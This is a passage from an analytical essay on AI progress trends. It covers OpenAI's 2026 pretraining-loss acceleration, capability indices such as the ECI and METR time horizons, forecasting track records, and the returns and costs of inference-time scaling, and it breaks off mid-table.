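The stall at OpenAI then ended abruptly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data on 13 models for METR. OpenAI had tested each model on the same held-out text from its own codebase. METR fitted two straight lines, meeting at a break, to loss against release date, and the fit was best with the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR excluded an even newer internal model from the fit.

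At those rates, OpenAI reduced its loss by about 0.12 in the nine months to November 2026, compared with about 0.07 in the more than three years before the break. The sevenfold difference between the rates is less certain than the change in trend. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), and only some of the 13 models came out after the break.

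One possible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together at once. It could then have trained larger models in quick succession on chips it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra leave enough time for this, since outsiders estimate that a very large training run takes three to four months. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and chips. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone finds a better one.

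Anthropic's curve gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had never flattened as OpenAI's had. This difference would be expected if OpenAI had more catching up to do. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. A milder acceleration at Anthropic would also still need some other cause.

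The change could also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but he mentions that Ord has raised the possibility and that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. He also reports a concern about tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared a tokenizer, but GPT-4o used a newer one with a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its early progress looks slower than it was, and METR's ratio of seven is too high. But a change of tokenizer in 2024 can't by itself explain a sudden fall in 2026.

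The test text is also all code. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as one of the choices that can improve pretraining. If OpenAI increased that amount in 2026, loss on its codebase would fall faster than loss on most other text. A second test set of ordinary prose would help to check this. Raschka would also like the same chart plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI used more compute or found a better way to train.

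### Why capability scores did not jump as well

If better prediction makes models more capable, such a sharp fall in loss should have raised capability scores too. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. At that rate, a fall of 0.12 would add very roughly 40 points, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4o and o3. One pair of models isn't enough to establish a reliable rate, but even a quarter of that effect should be noticeable. According to Techkoll, METR finds no matching break in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index.

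On December 5, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they turn extra output tokens into better results. The second ability can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. The researchers think OpenAI's models have relied on the two abilities in different proportions over time.

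Their idea could explain both halves of the record. Until early 2026, OpenAI's models would have improved mainly by making better use of long answers, with little change in loss. After that, more of the improvement would have come from better pretraining as gains from longer thinking slowed, and the index would have kept rising at about the same pace. In that case, longer thinking matters less to progress in 2026 than it did in 2024 and 2025. The researchers present this only as a possible explanation, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports. A developer could test it by checking whether OpenAI's 2026 models gain less from each additional token than earlier models did.

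If the hypothesis is right, it weakens part of Ord's case that inference is the only kind of compute scaling left, but it doesn't refute him. Better data and algorithms can also lower the loss, so the loss data don't show how much of the recent improvement came from more pretraining compute.

### What "algorithmic progress" includes

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The same day, his colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The largest training runs in early 2025 were about that size, so much larger training runs can't be the main reason for these models' gains.

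This still doesn't settle how much came from longer thinking, since "algorithmic progress" can include it. Ho and Berg treat reasoning training as an algorithmic innovation because it made models better with little extra training compute. If someone compares capability with training compute and attributes the rest of the improvement to algorithms, that includes any gain from writing ten times as many tokens. To measure that gain separately, they would have to record how much inference compute each model used to get its score.

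Better data can also count as algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han paired model designs with public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on each combination with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

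Patel and Han warn that large models may gain less from careful data selection, because they can learn from nearly any useful data. They also think better model designs mattered mainly because they let developers train much larger models without training breaking down. If so, comparing designs at a fixed, small amount of compute misses most of the benefit.

The same difficulty affects any attempt to divide progress neatly between algorithms and compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations 4 times as efficient. The developer needs both the design and the compute for the larger run to get the fourfold gain. Long reasoning and RL depend on each other in much the same way.

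### An experiment to separate the causes

A developer could separate these effects by running old and new models at equal inference budgets. The cleanest version would give the same RL training to two pretrained models, one old and one new. The developer would save each model before and after RL, then test all four copies on new problems with a small and a large inference budget. These eight combinations would show how much pretraining, RL and longer thinking each add alone, and how much of the gain appears only when they are combined.

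If the new model's lead over the old one is nearly as large with 1,000 tokens as with 100,000, most of the lead came from training. If the lead appears only at 100,000 tokens, users need the extra inference to get it. Testing both models at more than two token budgets would show where each one stops improving.

The details could easily bias the result. The developer should let an older model use its budget in whatever way works best, such as repeated attempts and a vote, or it will waste tokens on long reasoning it was never trained to do. The developer should give a reasoning model its limit in advance, because cutting it off mid-solution would understate its ability. Budgets should be set in arithmetic operations or money as well as tokens, since a larger model uses more compute per token.

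Outsiders can run a simpler version of this comparison with public models. It would show how much progress remains when spending per task is held fixed, which is what matters to a user with a fixed budget. It couldn't isolate RL's share of that progress, because new public models also benefit from better pretraining and data. Ord made the same point, writing that his comparison would be easy for the leading companies and hard for everyone else.

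Open models help only a little in measuring how much reasoning contributes. DeepSeek published both the reasoning model R1 and V3, the base model it was built from. Comparing the two doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of reasoning because, as Ho and Berg point out, DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the output of an earlier version of R1.

A reader replying to Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests an easier check, which is to compare how quickly inference costs double on METR's tasks with how quickly the time horizon doubles. If costs grow faster, each hour of human work that a model can replace is becoming more expensive, and at least some of the rise in the time horizon probably depends on growing inference budgets. If costs grow more slowly, the trend looks affordable, but that wouldn't show how much of the progress came from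 longer thinking, because falling prices can offset a large increase in the number of tokens.

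## How forecasts drawn from the 2024 and 2025 trends have fared

A forecaster can extend a trend without knowing its causes, and will be right for as long as those causes last. Critics who allege overfitting say that people extended the fast gains that followed o1 even though those gains depended on a short burst of RL scaling. Two years of data are enough to check forecasts for 2025 and 2026, but not for 2030.

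### How a perfect fit can mislead

A hypothetical capability index depends on pretraining compute and RL compute. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 4. Pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude, which adds 6 points. RL compute starts from almost nothing and grows a hundredfold a year, which adds 8. For two years the index rises by 14 points a year, so a straight line fits it perfectly.

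Once RL catches up, both inputs grow fourfold a year and RL adds only 2.4 points a year. After two more years, the trend line is about 11 points too high. More careful curve fitting wouldn't have prevented this error, because the early scores contain no sign of the coming change.

| Points added per year | Pretraining | RL | Better data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 14 |
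| Years 3 and 4, nothing replaces the lost RL growth | 6 | 2.4 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Years 3 and 4, better data replaces it | 6 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 14 |

In the last row, a forecaster who extended the trend line gets the right total for the wrong reason. Another who predicted the RL slowdown is right about that, but wrong if they concluded that the index would slow too. The index alone isn't enough to tell which forecaster understood what was driving it.

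### The breaks in 2024

The ECI comes from a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The team fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any straight line over time comes from the data.

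Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend using the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and kept the date that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

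That interval ends just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, but they could still be the cause, because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet. If scores jumped when reasoning models arrived and then rose faster, joined lines could only approximate the jump by bending before it. A September 2026 update by Epoch AI fits the two groups separately and finds that scores rise 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is already 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, the lines cross about seven months earlier, so a jump in September would produce a bend at roughly the April date that Epoch AI estimated.

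In April 2026, Epoch AI tested two separate lines against seven other kinds of curve. It fitted each one to the early part of the record and measured how well the fit predicted later scores, mainly over the next six months. Separate lines did best overall on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of maths benchmarks. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the data can't show whether progress has settled at a new steady pace or is still speeding up.

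Tests can also easily detect a break where none exists. When Ho and colleagues generated artificial records with no speed-up, their test for a doubling of the pace still detected one 38% of the time on average. On the real record, the test found a 1.95-fold speed-up, just under their threshold.

METR's time horizons show a similar change. They doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but Epoch AI finds that growth became 40% faster in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite METR's original paper for a larger possible change, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four. That paper came out in March 2025, so either rate could have been used as a forecast then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a time horizon of 56 minutes. Projected nine months ahead from that figure, the slower rate gives 137 minutes and the faster one gives 267. Claude Opus 4.5, released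 that November, reached 289. The faster rate came much closer, although the interval around the Opus figure, 109 to 1,225 minutes, includes both forecasts.

The record also combines companies that may have sped up at different times. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer argues that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no break then, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Some people credit coding agents that help with AI development, but nostalgebraist suspects that it was the same speed-up from large-scale RL, arriving later.

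Epoch AI's scores fit this account. OpenAI set ten of the twelve records between September 2024 and April 2026. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second figure is rough because it covers only eight months and each score could be off by a few points. If nostalgebraist is right, the apparent second acceleration reflects a company that sped up later taking the lead, rather than the whole field speeding up again, so forecasters have less reason to expect a third.

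### Whether the index was rescaled

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set an ECI record of 174. Epoch AI's September trend line, fitted to models released by June, gives 168 for that week, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174, so the new record is at the top of the expected range.

Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to estimate uncertainty better and to compare models directly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the change moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

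The average may hide larger changes in the top models' scores. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a score of 166, while Bogaart and colleagues give it 169. The difference could come from the new method or from new benchmark results. If the method also added 3 points to Fable 5.2's score, Fable 5.2 would still be above the trend, but by 3 points instead of 6.

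Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, raises another problem. Rearranging the formula for the index gives

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α.

A score of 99% puts a model 4.6/α above the benchmark's difficulty, 99.9% puts it 6.9/α above, and 100% implies infinite capability. One way to avoid the infinite value is to count a perfect score as slightly less than perfect, but the choice of how much less can change the result. This choice affects the strongest models most, because they get the most near-perfect scores.

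The timing of releases also affects how well a forecast appears to hold. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, and no model released in the next 12 weeks scored higher, so by the start of September the record was almost 3 points below the trend line. Someone checking that week could have concluded that progress was slowing. Bogaart and colleagues are similarly careful about Fable 5.2, which they call just one data point.

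### Four predictions

The table gives the pace between selected records. It uses Epoch AI's September data, except for the final score.

| Period | Change in the record | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to April 2025 | 136.6 (o1-mini) to 147.1 (o3) | 18 |
| April to December 2025 | 147.1 to 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 12 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 155.1 to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 15 |
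| June to November 2026 | 162.5 to 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 27 |

The last figure falls to about 20 if the new method accounts for 3 points. All four figures are uncertain by several points a year because they cover such short periods.

Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, because developers had only one internet to train on. He gave no date, and "as people knew it" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome. OpenAI's nearly flat pretraining loss through 2025 fits his prediction. The steady fall in Anthropic's loss and the sharp fall in OpenAI's since February 2026 don't fit it, unless pretraining has changed enough to count as something new.

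Forecasts that AI progress as a whole would slow were badly wrong. Extending the old trend also gave forecasts that were too low, by an amount that depends on the fit. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted at the start of September 2024 was slightly too low over the following year. Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning, extended to November 2026, reaches 146, 28 points below the actual record.

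Forecasters who looked at the causes of the trends could have done better than those who extended them. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He expected companies to raise that spending quickly to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and to make big gains while the method was new. Companies did make big gains, but they don't publish enough about their RL spending to check whether it rose as much as he expected.

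In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI predicted that growth in RL compute would slow within about a year, once RL took up a large share of training, and that progress in reasoning models might slow too. The slowdown in progress has not happened. The slowest period in the table came before 2026, and progress was faster after that period.

You was probably right about compute. If RL compute had grown at the early pace from DeepSeek-R1's level, it would have passed 10²⁶ operations before the end of 2025. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than that for all their training, so if Anthropic began with about as much RL compute as DeepSeek, its RL compute can't have kept growing at that pace. Other companies may have gone further. Epoch AI could only estimate that Grok 4's RL compute was between 10% and 100% of its pretraining compute, so even in that case it isn't clear when RL caught up with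 pretraining.

The mechanism seems to have worked as You described, while something else made up the difference. He had suggested that better data or algorithms might keep reasoning models improving quickly, and Anthropic now credits algorithms with most of its recent gains. His forecast about compute therefore deserves more credit than it would get if judged by the ECI alone.

Toby Ord's judgement in November 2025 is harder to assess. He thought cheap RL scaling was nearly over but allowed for "another jump or two". Over the next year the record rose 21 points from the 153 that Gemini 3 Pro held that month, slightly more than the 18-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. If RL produced most of that gain, the jumps Ord allowed for may already have happened, and progress in 2027 will be the proper test of his view. If better pretraining produced most of it, he could still be right about RL, but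 his wider claim that inference was the only kind of compute scaling left would look wrong.

His forecast did not rule out fast progress from other sources, so the record of 174 does not refute it. A direct test would use data on RL compute and on how much each increase in it improves a model at a fixed answer length.

### A forecast based on compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, try to keep the trend while allowing its main cause to change. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A, so Y = F(AC) for some function F. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute E:

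dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

Whitfill and colleagues then use the historical record. OpenAI's total compute for research and training grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025, and time horizons also grew at a constant rate. In their setup, both can be true only if F is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in AC multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If training and experiments also keep the same shares of the total, then

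g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R,

where g_Y is the growth rate of the time horizon, g_R is the growth rate of research and training compute, and γ is the exponent of the power law. The paper estimates γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. It also cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that figure, ten times as much compute for both training and experiments multiplies the time horizon by nearly 8, once the better algorithms have arrived.

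These growth rates are measured on a log scale, so compute growth halves when it slows from fourfold to twofold a year. A time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. Models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

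The paper tests the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes share the same training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for how the developers balanced model size and data. The larger models still fell slightly below the line. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for such diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven, though this change rests on only two families of models.

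They also assume that compute, rather than human or AI labor, limits research. Including human researchers in the calculation makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they deliberately exclude the possibility that AI systems speed up algorithmic progress without more compute, in which case the forecast would no longer apply.

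The paper's equations leave out inference-time compute, so if time horizons grew partly because models used more tokens per task, the paper credits that growth to training and research compute. The 2024 break also fits the paper's model poorly, because growth in time horizons sped up by 40% or more while the paper treats OpenAI's compute growth as roughly steady. Reasoning models look like a sudden jump in A, which the equation for A doesn't predict, and another such jump could cancel much of the projected delay.

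Anthropic's recent models offer a rough early test. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a 2026 model trained with under 10²⁶ used at most three times as much. If training runs stopped growing while experiments kept expanding at the old rate, growth in the time horizon would fall by about half, assuming λ/β is 0.95. Anthropic's ECI scores instead rose faster. This suggests that the size of training runs is a poor guide to future progress, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because the ECI is a different measure, the compute estimate is an outsider's, and Anthropic may have greatly expanded its experiments. The main forecast can't be checked until around 2028.

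### When to trust the line

In 2025 and 2026, forecasts that extended the reasoning trend were more accurate than forecasts that RL's limits would slow overall progress. Developers had several ways to improve a model and could move money and people to whichever worked best, so a limit on one method was weak evidence about overall progress. Scott Alexander relies on a similar pattern when he expects new paradigms to continue the old trend.

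Looking at causes worked better in late 2024, when a cheap new input had appeared but had barely affected the past data. It should also work better when a limit applies to something every method needs. RL, pretraining and experiments all use chips and money, so a developer can't escape a general slowdown in compute by switching between them. The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues forecast is therefore a more serious threat to the trend than the end of cheap RL, even if their dates are far too precise.

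The evidence for extrapolation covers short periods, because Epoch AI judged its curves mainly on predictions six months ahead, and never more than twelve. A correct forecast of the ECI also does not amount to a correct forecast of useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the two models at the top of the index both fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on its own tasks.

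Extending the trend to 2030 assumes that developers will find a new source of progress each time an old one runs out. They have clearly done this once since 2023, when OpenAI turned to reasoning models as gains from pretraining slowed, and perhaps again in 2026.

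## Whether longer thinking keeps paying, in accuracy and in cost

Longer thinking would stop driving progress if extra tokens no longer improved answers, or if the improvement cost more than anyone would pay. The accuracy of small open models levels off after about ten thousand tokens on a problem, while the leading models of 2026 still solve additional problems after ten million.

### Where small models stop improving

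Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested s1 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, both open models with 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 32 reasoning budgets, from 500 to 16,000 tokens, and enforced them by inserting "Wait" or cutting the reasoning off. The table shows accuracy on 60 AIME problems and the gains calculated from those accuracies.

| Budget in tokens | R1-32B accuracy | Gain per extra 500 tokens | s1-32B accuracy | Gain per extra 500 tokens |
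|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | | 24.8% | |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 3.2 points | 33.2% | 2.8 points |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 2.2 | 41.8% | 2.2 |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 0.9 | 44.5% | 0.7 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 0.9 | 47.1% | 0.7 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 0.3 | 47.6% | 0.1 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | −0.1 | 45.8% | −0.2 |

Gains per added token would shrink even if each doubling of the budget raised accuracy by the same amount, so the shrinking gains are less bad than they look. For R1, going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added 8.7 points, and going from 4,000 to 8,000 added 7.3. But the next doubling added only 1.1, so returns fell sharply after about 8,000 tokens. A limit of 8,000 would have achieved 96% of the best accuracy with two-thirds of the tokens.

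The fall at the end, which gives the paper its title, is much less certain. R1 lost 0.9 points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, or about half a problem out of 60. The team also counted how often a longer budget turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, and reports that harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones from about 7,000 tokens. Each harmful change removes one right answer and each helpful change adds one, so accuracy should have peaked at about 7,000 tokens. It peaked at 12,000 instead, so the two results can't both be right as described. On GPQA Diamond, R1's accuracy fell further, from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, but that is only about five questions out of 198.

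Overthinking does happen, though the size of the effect is unclear. The team read 80 of the harmful changes. In 54, the model had the right answer, explicitly reconsidered it and rejected it. In another 16, it tried a second valid method and made a mistake, and in the other 10 it had begun to repeat itself. Inserting "Wait" might itself provoke this, so the team also looked at 312 answers in which R1 had written more than 8,000 tokens without an inserted "Wait". The longer answers were less accurate there too, but this is weak evidence of overthinking because the model also writes more when the problem is harder.

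The best token budget depended heavily on a problem's difficulty. On a set of 500 school contest problems, accuracy peaked at 1,000 to 1,500 tokens for the easiest problems and at around 7,500 to 8,000 for the hardest. Using the same budget for every problem therefore wastes tokens on easy problems and stops too early on hard ones.

### How accuracy falls as problems grow

Laber and colleagues varied the size of the problem instead of the budget. They tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all of which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The four tasks were adding up a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given place in a list. Each problem had between 2 and 500 items, with 100 problems of each size, and the models could write up to 75,000 tokens. Accuracy fell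 roughly exponentially with size:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the number of items, p₀ is the accuracy on the smallest problems, and p∞ is the accuracy on very large ones, which for a yes-or-no question may be the 50% expected from guessing. The scale ν measures capability, since doubling ν doubles the problem size at which accuracy has dropped by a given amount.

We would expect an exponential if a model had the same small chance of making a mistake on every item. For addition, ν rose from about 26 in the smallest model to about 364 in the largest. Ignoring guesses, that means the error rate per item fell from 3.7% to 0.3%. ν grew in proportion to the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so a model twice the size could handle problems about 1.6 times as large.

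Correct solutions also got longer as problems grew, following a power law. In the list task, doubling the list made them 43% to 48% longer. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but their solutions were not systematically shorter, so a developer who paid for more parameters saved no tokens. This may be partly because all five models learned from the same source and copied its habits, including the length of its solutions.

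### Why returns are largest in the middle

Extra attempts help most when a model is competent at a task but not yet reliable. By the formula for repeated attempts, with equally hard problems and a perfect checker, doubling the number of attempts raises a success rate of S to

1 − (1 − S)² = S + S(1 − S).

The gain is S(1 − S), which is 25 points when S is 50%, 9 points when S is 10% or 90%, and about 1 point when S is 1% or 99%. Inference scaling will therefore look useless on a benchmark that is far too hard or nearly solved, even if the same model would gain a lot on a benchmark of medium difficulty.

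A single long chain of thought works differently, because the model keeps only its latest answer. Say that each further stretch of reasoning turns a wrong answer right with probability v, and a right answer wrong with probability u. If accuracy is A, it changes by (1 − A)v − Au, which reaches zero when

A = v / (u + v).

With v at 6% and u at 4%, accuracy climbs towards 60% and stays there however long the model thinks. For accuracy to fall, as Zhou and colleagues report, u has to grow or v has to shrink as the text gets longer. A shrinking v is plausible because a model will probably find the easy corrections first.

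If a model has a test that accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, it can safely keep any answer that passes. Then u drops to zero and the ceiling rises to 100%, although the model may need a very long time to get there. Real tests are less reliable, and v is zero for some problems because the model lacks the necessary idea. Still, being able to test answers is the main reason that code and maths can benefit from so much more thinking than, say, medical advice.

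### How far this carries over to frontier models

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar experiment on a far larger scale. They tested up to 12 models on each of seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI and Anthropic had released the models between April 2025 and April 2026. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the limits were 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. When a model's context filled up, it summarized its work and carried on.

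Larger token budgets clearly helped in cybersecurity, on expert-level maths (FrontierMath), on command-line tasks (TerminalBench) and on very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam). They helped much less on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against doctors' criteria. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, every model levelled off on HealthBench within the budget evaluators normally use. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve.

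The frontier models spread their millions of extra tokens over many separate stretches of reasoning, with tool use, test results, summaries and new submissions in between, rather than simply thinking a thousand times longer than R1 and s1. McFadyen and colleagues limited each stretch to 16,000 tokens because other researchers had found that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaks there. The largest budget in the experiment on the small models was also 16,000 tokens, so the two sets of results fit together quite well. One uninterrupted chain of thought may stop improving accuracy fairly soon in frontier models too, but an agent that gets new information between stretches can keep improving for much longer.

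Some of the gain depends on help that a user could not provide. In one version of the experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers, with feedback on whether each was correct, and the run ended at the first success. In the other, the model got no feedback and had to decide when to stop. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark, most of all on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. But because these scores rely on a perfect check of each answer, they are closer to coverage than to the accuracy a user would get. The FrontierMath result is also based on only 12 problems.

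McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, reaching harder tasks and solving them more consistently. This matches the small-model finding that better models mainly make fewer mistakes. The curves have the same shape as those of small models, but the plateau moves as models improve. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also describes scores that typically flatten as one model gets more reasoning time, so even current models plateau on some tasks.

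AISI measured how much extra tokens lengthen the time horizon, using a stricter version that requires 80% reliability. For the best models on its cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, or one doubling for each 2.9-fold increase in tokens. For another recent model, the horizon went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, or one doubling for each 3.2-fold increase.

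Larger token budgets made recent progress look faster, but progress was also fast when the budget stayed fixed. AISI found that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

### Ord's worry about the cost of agents

Even if longer runs keep working, they might cost more than the people they replace. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), points out that METR's chart of time horizons doesn't show cost. Since 2019, models have grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they write per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency has also improved enormously, so the net effect on cost isn't obvious. If costs grow faster than time horizons, he argues, the chart will resemble Formula 1 racing, showing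 what is possible rather than what is practical.

Ord proposes an "hourly" cost, the cost of doing a task at the model's 50% time horizon divided by that horizon in hours of human work. He used a chart from METR's report on GPT-5, which plots each model's time horizon against the amount that may be spent on running it. METR's total spending is no use for this because METR lets models run until their scores stop improving, and often well beyond that, so some of the money doesn't improve the scores.

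Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so a constant hourly cost appears as a diagonal line. Ord looked for the "sweet spot" on each curve, where the hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, the horizon grows more slowly than the spending. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their most cost-effective task lengths, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. They cost far more near the limit of the task lengths they could handle. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, and o3 rose to $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, which it would fail half the time. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task, so each doubling of task length multiplied the total cost by nearly ten.

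Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable growth in inference compute explains part of METR's trend. If so, real use of agents would fall increasingly behind the trend.

The cost figures for OpenAI's models are weak, as Ord himself says. METR estimated them from the costs of o1, an unusually expensive model, and he suspects the true costs were several times lower. Without o3 and GPT-5, little of the upward trend remains. His analysis also covered only a handful of models, all now old.

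Another problem with the method is that the dollar figures on the chart are the most a model may spend on any one task. METR derives the time horizon from successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. When the limit rises, a model may finish a few tasks much longer than its horizon, which raises the horizon slightly. Ord's calculation then divides the cost of those very long tasks by the much shorter horizon. In METR's public data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of about $1.29 at public token prices. On the chart, it reached a horizon in that range only with a limit of more than $10.

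### Larger tasks and a larger share of human cost

Ryan Greenblatt accepts that inference bills are rising but distinguishes two reasons in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Models now do bigger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them. The compute for a given job may also cost more relative to paying a person to do it. Only the second brings AI closer to being uneconomic, so he would reserve the term "inference scaling" for that.

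He expects a model's cost to grow in proportion to the length of the task at first, as a person's does. As the model nears the limit of its ability, each further increase in length takes disproportionately more compute. A better model might be slightly cheaper at every length, but its main advantage is that its cost stays proportional up to longer tasks. Developers can repeat that kind of progress many times without raising the model's cost as a share of a person's. But a model that reaches longer tasks only by raising that share will eventually stop being cheaper than a person.

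Beyond the range where compute grows in proportion to task length, Greenblatt suggests as an illustration that eight times the compute might double the time horizon in areas where answers are easy to check. If a model costs 3% as much as a person on its present tasks, doubling the task length would then raise its cost eightfold and the person's twofold, bringing the model to 12% of the human cost. The table compares this with proportional cost and with the rate that AISI's results imply.

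| Compute needed to double the task length | Share of human cost at the start | After one doubling | After two | After three |
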